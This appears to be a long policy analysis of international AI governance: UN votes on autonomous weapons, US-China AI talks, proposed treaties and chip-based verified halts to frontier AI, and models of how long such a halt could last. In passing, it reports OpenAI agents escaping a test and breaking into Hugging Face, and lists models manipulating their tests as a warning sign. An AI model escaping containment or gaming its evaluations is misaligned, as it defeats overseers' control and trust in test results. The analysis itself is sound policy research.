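| Vote | Subject | For | Against | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
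| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | For | Against |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | For | Against |
| 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | Against | Against |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | Against | Against |
| October 2026, in committee | Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | Against | Against |

These resolutions bind nobody, so states can vote for one without committing to anything. Fewer states back more specific commitments. About 100 wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In March 2026, the number ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose within a week from just over 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over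 half of the convention's 128 parties.

### How one state can block a text

The convention's members decide by consensus, as the working group on biological weapons does, so any one of them can block a proposal or hold up procedure. In November 2024, Russia refused to accept the rules for the annual meeting unless the meeting restricted observers' participation, so delegates met informally instead (Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

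A review conference, held every five years or so, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

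The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to a fourteenth year of talks.

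Both have a point. The group previously had to list elements, and now it has to draft an instrument. The United States and Russia had also allowed the experts' report to pass in September, so they seem to object less to discussing possible rules than to being bound by them. But the decision doesn't restrict any weapons, and any member can block the result in 2028.

A protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, so Russia could let other states adopt one and stay out itself. It presumably blocks one because a treaty with a hundred members would put pressure on states that refused to join. Supporters could get around the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as Canada and others did to complete the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Negotiators of an autonomous weapons treaty would likewise have to accept weaker rules or go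 without the main producers.

### Inspecting software

Cold War missile limits worked partly because satellites could count silos. An autonomous weapon may look identical to one that a human controls, because both have a camera, a processor and a radio. The difference can be a software setting that determines whether the drone waits for an operator's approval. An army could install different code on ten thousand drones the day after an inspector examined it.

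Inspecting the code would also endanger the army that allowed it. An enemy that learned how a drone recognises a tank could disguise its tanks or build decoys. The trade-off between transparency and security is particularly bad here, because the code that inspectors would need to check for compliance is also what an enemy would most like to see.

Even an observed attack may not reveal a violation. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a strike. If a drone hits its target after jamming has cut its radio link, no operator can have approved the final approach, but one may have chosen the target beforehand. A human can also approve a strike without deciding anything. An operator who has to answer requests from 600 drones in an hour has six seconds for each, and could obey a rule requiring human approval by pressing a button every time.

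Defenders of new rules reply that most of the law of war has no inspectors. Armies put the rules in their manuals, lawyers review new weapons, and courts sometimes punish offenders. In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people, with no inspection system, before any army had used them widely. A rule on use is also easier to police than a rule on possession, because violations leave wreckage and witnesses.

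The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, and it did not provide for inspectors. The ban held mostly where the victim could retaliate in kind. Germany, Britain and the other main European powers had large stocks of gas in the Second World War and did not use it against each other on the battlefield, but Italy used gas in Ethiopia from 1935, and Japan used it in China.

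Many armies could retaliate with autonomous weapons, which may discourage others from using them first, but only if each side would rather that neither used them. An army that keeps losing drones to jamming may prefer both sides to have autonomous ones. Countries may also abandon a ban when a weapon becomes useful again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Rules without inspection can therefore restrain armies that see little need for a weapon, or that fear its use by others, but they are much weaker in a war where autonomy is a clear advantage.

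### Four steps between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have taken four steps on AI risks since 2024, and none limits what either side may build.

| Step | Form | What it asks of each side |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | A principle in both governments' written accounts | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | An agreement to talk | To attend meetings |
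| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | An agreement to set up a means of contact | To alert the other side, in circumstances not yet defined |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | An oral understanding, described by one side | Unclear |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, quoted in CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, called the affirmation the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries. It is closer to a statement than an agreement, because it neither defines human control nor provides a way to verify it, and neither government was known to want a machine to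 make the decision.

It also leaves out the systems that inform the decision. A human might order a launch because AI had mistaken a flock of birds for incoming missiles. The 2025 resolution on nuclear command demanded human control and oversight of the whole system, including communications, and six nuclear-armed states, including the United States but not China, voted against it.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue will cover risks and benefits, and the two countries will set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times'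 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

If an American company's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could use the incident channel to quickly say that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so the message would need evidence, such as the agents' logs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would also fail if one side didn't answer, as happened when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023 and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

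Trump and Xi took the latest step when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he presented the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

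No written statement contains this understanding. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

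Bessent's own wording leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. At one point he mentioned any military decision, and at another only the launch of a major operation. Under the narrower version, a general could order an attack and let a thousand drones choose their own targets. The understanding would then permit the weapons under discussion in Geneva, where the United States was opposing binding rules that same week. It may still be useful if officials turn it into a written rule, but for now Beijing could deny having agreed to it.

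### Why both governments reject a slowdown

American leaders oppose slowing down mainly because they think the United States is ahead. In September, Trump put the lead over China at one to two years and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that rushed regulation would make the United States lose the race. Bessent said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American companies to stay at the frontier.

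After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump softened his tone somewhat. He told reporters that the technology might be "too super" and that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules. But he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports.

Chinese leaders talk more openly about the danger. Xi warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control". But according to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, his government rejects calls for a slowdown because it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Dario Amodei had given Beijing grounds for suspicion by proposing that democracies keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they could pace development. China's foreign ministry answered that "narratives of threat" disrupt the global governance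 of AI.

The Chinese objection resembles those of Japan's naval officers in the 1930s and the Soviet test-ban negotiator in 1961, who opposed a halt that would preserve a rival's lead. The United States is already trying to slow China by other means. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented through data centres abroad. The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

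A deal would have to assure Washington that China had stopped too, without keeping China permanently in second place. Neither government has proposed such a deal.

Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, suggests "AI safety in parallel", with each country reducing the risks for its own security whatever the other does. Nixon gave up biological weapons for similar reasons. This approach could work for precautions that require little effort or that mainly protect the country taking them, such as keeping AI from terrorists. It would not produce a slowdown, because a state that slows down alone falls behind.

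### A pact between governments that don't trust each other

Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering, argues that the United States and China don't need to trust each other to make a pact on AI. She says they will not agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, but neither gains if AI systems escape control or help someone make a biological weapon. She would limit the pact to preventing such catastrophes.

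She also thinks the two sides should negotiate when to slow down rather than how fast to develop AI. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was likely to arrive before the safeguards were ready, both countries would slow or stop specified work before reaching it.

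She thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make detection likely enough, and the penalties heavy enough, that each side prefers to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a cheater gains 2 if nobody notices (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 if the rival catches it and resumes the race (1 instead of 3). A cheater therefore loses on average if the chance of being caught is above 50%. If other penalties, such as lost trade, raised the loss to 6, that threshold would fall to 25%.

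This argument, which the INF Treaty supports, is a good answer to the claim that rivals must become friends before they can make a deal. But the pact still needs inspectors or instruments that can catch cheating often enough, a problem that the proposals for a verified halt are meant to solve. Most of Wagman's warning signs appear inside companies, where only insiders can measure them. Penalties are difficult too. The FATF puts pressure on countries with weak controls by listing them publicly, which makes banks wary of them, but it has never listed the United States or China.

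The warning signs would also probably appear first in the country that is ahead. If only that country had to stop, China might like the pact, but the United States would refuse it. If both had to stop, China would be stopping before it reached the danger itself, and would want to know how long it had to stay behind.

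## Proposals for a verified halt to frontier AI

Wagman's pact needs a reliable way to catch cheating. Since November 2025, researchers have published three proposals for halting frontier AI that try to provide one. All three depend on controlling chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and only a few factories can make them.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | What inspectors have to detect |
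|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research that advances frontier AI | Use of existing models, and small training runs | Hidden chips, forbidden training at declared sites, secret research |
| Hardwired pause, October 2026 | Production of chips that can train new models | Production of chips that only run approved models | Chips that can train, whether new or left over |
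| AI 2040: Plan A, July 2026 | Progress beyond a ceiling that rises in steps until the mid-2030s, then pauses | Use of AI up to the ceiling | Hidden chips, forbidden work at declared sites |

### A treaty against large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model. The limit is in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

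A training run below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would ban larger runs.

That ceiling is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The authors would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

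The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these groups and bring them under inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. A company with 50 chips in its office might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

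The next table lists the paper's estimates of how hard it is to find a group of chips, alongside the time that group would need to reach the ban's threshold. The times are based on the paper's assumption that the chips run at half their top speed.

| H100 chips in one place | How hard they are to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
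| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 (the limit for undeclared chips) | Difficult | 2 years |

Large sites are easy to spot partly because they use so much power. Ten thousand H100 chips need roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling, while sixteen need about 22 kilowatts, the same as three home chargers for electric cars. To find smaller groups of chips, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and tips from insiders.

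Inspectors might therefore miss a group of a few hundred chips that could exceed the limit within weeks. The resulting model would still be far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so one such failure would not defeat the treaty. A missed group would matter more if training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years.

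For this reason the treaty would also restrict research. Governments would have to stop research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across many small sites, or produce better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so the chips could be connected with cables too slow for training. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

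### Who can order an inspection, and what happens to outsiders

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. However, every member of an executive council must consent to each inspection. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The AI treaty could adopt that rule if it had a larger council, but Washington and Beijing might not sign without a veto.

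The draft partly compensates by giving both governments all the information the treaty's technical staff collect, and by encouraging them to use their own spies and satellites. These would probably find a large secret data centre. Finding a smaller one inside a military base might require an inspection, which its owner could block.

Other countries would also have to stop. According to Scher and colleagues, an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. Members could keep using chips under inspection, which would give other countries a reason to join.

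If a country or company tried to build superintelligence, treaty members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would agree not to treat such an attack on themselves as aggression, but a country outside the treaty might regard it as an act of war. The threat would also be hard to believe if the country had nuclear weapons. The strikes on Iran destroyed much of its enrichment equipment, but inspectors then lost track of its uranium.

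The authors acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as confidence-building measures. In 2025 they thought the full treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that AI progress could make it less effective.

### Making chips that cannot train

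In October 2026, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described a different approach in the Indian newspaper Mint. They belong to a group of researchers who call it a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that run approved models quickly but are impractical for training. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the old ones.

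The plan depends on a handful of suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. It argues that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips because it would be too large and complex.

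Two of these choke points are politically difficult. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so it probably couldn't sign a treaty in the usual way. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also has a growing chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

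Some chips that run only one model already exist. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the company Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into the silicon. Its chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a general-purpose AI chip. But each new model requires a new chip, so these chips are a poor purchase while companies keep releasing better models. The Berkeley professors point out that a pause would remove much of this disadvantage.

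A hardwired chip would also make inspection easier. An inspector who finds an ordinary AI chip has to determine how it is used. After the phase-out, an inspector who finds a training chip would only need to check whether it belongs to one of the few research sites permitted to have such chips. The Acheson-Lilienthal report applied the same reasoning to enrichment plants.

The pause would also make it harder for either side to restart the race quickly. Under the draft treaty, a government could expel the inspectors and put its declared chips back to work on training. A site with 100,000 H100s could then complete a run 1,000 times above the limit in about four months. Scher and colleagues accept that such a short breakout time is a weakness, and estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if existing chips and the factories were gone. The hardwired pause falls between these cases because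 the factories would keep running and could return to old designs. Since most of them are in Taiwan and other places politically closer to Washington than to Beijing, China might worry that the United States could get new training chips first.

The professors think that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They argue that going well beyond current models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheater would have to convince everyone that those chips were being used for something else. Economic incentives would also help. If income from approved AI raised the payoff for mutual restraint in the earlier example from 3 to 4, the halt would survive a detection delay of thirteen periods instead of six.

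Until the old chips are gone, inspectors would still have to find them. The professors accept that a pause may fail without a thorough count, and *The Closing Window* (2026) describes chips already sold as considerably harder to track than new production. The professors' article also doesn't propose limits on research, so an approved model that was good at AI research could help develop cheaper training methods while running on a legal chip.

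The professors' plan requires Washington and Beijing to be patient enough to value future cooperation above an immediate lead. The professors acknowledge that this patience may be lacking, and they do not claim that the two governments are ready to agree. The plan also requires someone to regulate the companies whose models win approval, since a ban on new models would protect those companies from competition.

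### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 but does not expect to prevent it. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments achieve this delay.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate existing ones. They would then put almost all chips in licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. Companies could keep training and selling new models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time.

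In the mid-2030s, both countries would stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans and use it mainly to learn how to make more powerful systems safe. In the story, this pause lasts about five years, until around 2040, and follows a long period of controlled progress, whereas the draft treaty would stop most progress at the start.

The group estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips from power use and sales records. If a country owned the equivalent of 10 million H100s, it might still be hiding the other 1.5%, or 150,000, which is more than the largest site in the table above has. Running them all in one place would take roughly 200 megawatts, which would be difficult to conceal.

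The group calculates that even if a government hid that share and used it to build the most dangerous AI it could, the government would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The response window would be longer than the planned pause. But this estimate depends on how much a secret project can achieve with relatively few chips. *Additional research for plan a* reports that the planners disagreed about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

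Plan A treats research differently than the draft treaty does. It slows the search for better algorithms and relies more on additional chips for progress, because chips are easier to monitor. It also calls for the ideas behind new systems to be public, so that outsiders can judge whether the systems are safe. Critics object that published ideas would help secret projects too. But if the two governments shared the research only with each other, each could still use a breakthrough secretly, and the public would know less about the danger.

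By the time the pause began, the data centres would contain AI much more capable than today's, and auditors would have to monitor both what it was doing and whether anyone was training a successor. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Plan A relies on sealed data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and on AI systems from other companies and countries to watch for suspicious behaviour. If the agreement collapsed during the pause, both governments would still have the advanced AI and all the chips needed to continue developing it.

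The plan openly assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, though the group tried to make everyone else behave realistically. In the story, China agrees because it shares American fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. The same reasoning makes it harder to explain why an American government that believed it was winning would offer one. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have already criticised the plan because they don't accept that superintelligence is so dangerous.

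### Human inspectors or new devices

Some of the equipment for monitoring chips does not exist yet. Alexander expects the devices in Plan A to take one or two years to develop. Scher and colleagues consider two to five years a reasonable estimate for secure controls built into chips, and say that until then inspectors would have to be on site or the chips switched off. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is urging engineers to start work on verification devices, kits that restrict existing chips to inference, and tools for auditors that protect private data.

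AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments do not have to wait to slow AI development. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. The inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a large training run, because it takes many people and a great deal of equipment.

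This answers the objection for known companies, but inspectors inside Anthropic or DeepSeek would learn little about a secret government laboratory, so the search for hidden chips would still be necessary. The inspectors would also learn how their rival builds its best models. They could not legally use that knowledge during a halt, but it would become valuable as soon as the halt ended. Anthropic and OpenAI have been reluctant to give full access even to independent evaluators, and would presumably resist Chinese officials much harder.

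Devices that reported only whether a site was complying would reduce this danger, as the missile sensor did in the INF talks. A halt could therefore start sooner with human inspectors, and better instruments might make both governments more willing to continue it.

### Verifying a ban on research

A ban on AI research would be hard to verify because no instrument can count ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 methods governments might use to check such a ban, but leaves open exactly what research to ban.

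Much AI research is hard to detect because it is done on a small scale. Scher cites an analysis of the technical improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the improvements with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without inspection.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need much more computing power to find out which are useful. A ban on large training runs would therefore also slow research. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor.

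He suggests resident auditors for companies that have declared themselves, like the inspectors that American regulators have kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance, and an AI system could read their code and report only apparent violations. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. If a model performed much better than its permitted training should allow, someone might have used a forbidden method. Like fallout from an atmospheric nuclear test, this evidence would appear away from the site of the violation, but only if the violator submitted the model for testing.

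Scher gives whistleblowers the highest priority for detecting secret projects. He suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. A similar American programme for financial crime has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also interview researchers, search buildings under international warrants, and run sting operations. He includes lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

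The chance that an insider will report a project depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each participant had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, a project with 500 people would have a 99% chance of being exposed that year, but one with 20 people would have only an 18% chance. The 99% figure is probably too high for a secretive state, since the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years.

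Scher expects a ban to work mainly because most researchers and investors obey the law. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. As AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors will have fewer people to interview, and software is easier to copy and hide than a human researcher. But governments can monitor an AI system constantly, with fewer of the legal and moral objections that apply to monitoring people.

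A research ban would probably stop most work at companies and universities, but it could not give the United States or China much confidence that the other had no small secret programme. In this respect it resembles the Biological Weapons Convention more than a limit on missiles. The chip controls would have to keep such a programme from turning its ideas into a frontier model.

### Knowledge that governments cannot recall

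The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* objects more broadly that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it noted that officials had flagged a vulnerability that could already be reproduced in rival systems. The article recommends controlling the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development.

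All three proposals try to keep people from getting enough chips to build models much more powerful than today's. They don't require anyone to forget how to build the current ones. Physicists in many countries have long understood how a nuclear bomb works, but a government still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium to make one. Knowledge can still shorten a breakout, as it did when Iran learned to run better centrifuges. A halt will therefore be harder to enforce if it begins after researchers find ways to train AI with much less computing power.

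The objection is strongest when a dangerous model already exists and anyone can download it. A limit on training would come too late for that model, so governments would have to control how people use it.

### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down, but in November 2026 he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Fudan University, Anthropic had earlier called for a mechanism that would let the leading laboratories slow or pause training together, and had argued that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

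If "infeasible" means that nobody could verify a pause, he is probably wrong about large training runs, at least while they need tens of thousands of chips from a few factories. He is more likely to be right about research. If he means that governments will not agree to a pause, recent evidence supports him, since neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed even a slowdown. But governments can change their views, and the head of a leading AI company has some influence over them.

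Whether a pause is desirable depends on its costs as well as the danger. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would delay useful technology, hurt the AI industry, give up the American lead, and risk exposing secrets. Governments would also gain powers they could abuse if they tracked chips and researchers. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people without AI's help against other threats, such as engineered pandemics.

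Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction sufficient reason for a halt. But such estimates don't settle the argument, because a halt is justified only if it reduces the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 200 years of AI's benefits, and a halt would delay those benefits by ten years. The halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. Two people who think AI equally dangerous today might still disagree about whether a halt would reduce the risk that much, if one expects safety researchers to use the time well and the other expects the halt to end in a renewed race.

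## How long a halt to frontier AI could last

A halt to frontier AI could weaken over time even if every government obeyed it. A cap on training compute restrains developers less as their methods improve, and as the stock of chips grows, each state has less time to respond if a rival breaks the agreement. Governments would also have to decide how the halt should end, because a collapse could start a faster race than the one they stopped.

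### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a developer limited to C operations can, after t years, train a model that would have taken C × g^t operations at the start. The draft treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the cap after three years will be as good as one 27 times larger with the original methods, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it will be as good as one 216 times larger, or about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

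To keep models from improving, governments would have to lower the cap at the same rate. After three years, the cap would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at g = 3 and 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP at g = 6. The second figure is below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which the draft treaty lets anyone train a model without permission.

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers a rate of about six from test scores, with a range from one (no progress) to 50. Its central estimate for the most advanced models alone is nine. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from three to 60. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, with a range from roughly 1.5 to 7.5, but this mainly measures gains in the efficiency of running finished models, not of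 training them.

Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a dangerous model. The last column below shows when someone could legally train one, assuming it would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, which is a thousand times the cap.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Gain after three years | Years until a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 times | 17 |
| 2.5 | 16 times | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27 times | 6.3 |
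| 6 | 216 times | 3.9 |
| 9 | 729 times | 3.1 |
| 60 | 216,000 times | 1.7 |

On these estimates, a fixed cap might work for 17 years or for less than two.

Progress under a cap might be slower than in the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements help large models far more than small ones. In very small models, all the improvements it tested together made training about 8 times as efficient. For models trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it estimates that switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer, which today's language models use, made training 352 times as efficient by itself. But that amount of computation is far below the proposed cap, so developers could keep exploiting improvements of this kind.

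*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing power researchers had used to develop past algorithmic improvements. It concluded that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that even doubling or halving a cap would make little difference.

A halt of more than a few months would therefore probably need limits on research too, as *The Closing Window* argues. If these limits slowed progress tenfold, the gain over three years would be only 1.4 times at g = 3, or 1.7 times at g = 6. With that slowdown, the cap could last for decades.

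AI systems that do research would make a halt harder to sustain. Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. That requires AI to take over more research tasks and also to get more research out of each chip, both fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability that progress would accelerate in this way. His model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, which a halt would restrict. Still, a treaty that lets people use existing models freely may need to stop them from using those models for AI research.

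### Growing compute and the response window

Even if algorithms did not improve, more chips would make a breakout faster. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by adopting the leader's methods (diffusion). Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

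If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower takes more than six months to catch up. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (not the discount factor used earlier) and u is the initial ratio of the speed of diffusion to the speed of the follower's own research. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.132, the follower catches up in 12 months. The full model, in which research accelerates, also starts at 12 months.

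A mutual pause keeps the gap between the two countries the same. But Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, which doubles its research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore needs less time to catch up. If the leader can respond as soon as it discovers the cheating, it has that same amount of time to do so.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a secret advance. In his example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. If one country cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they catch it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

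A cheat who is caught in time faces a race worth 1. The chance of not being caught in time is e^(−mw), where m is the rate of monitoring and w is the window, so cheating is worth 1 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average. That is no better than the 2.5 from keeping to the halt if the chance of being caught is at least 32%. This requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

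Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause instead of a race, so m can't exceed 0.0556. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Value of the pause after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
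| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 18.9, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, and both countries would do better to race. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither government would pay for the monitoring. The agreement fails even though nobody has cheated and the gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

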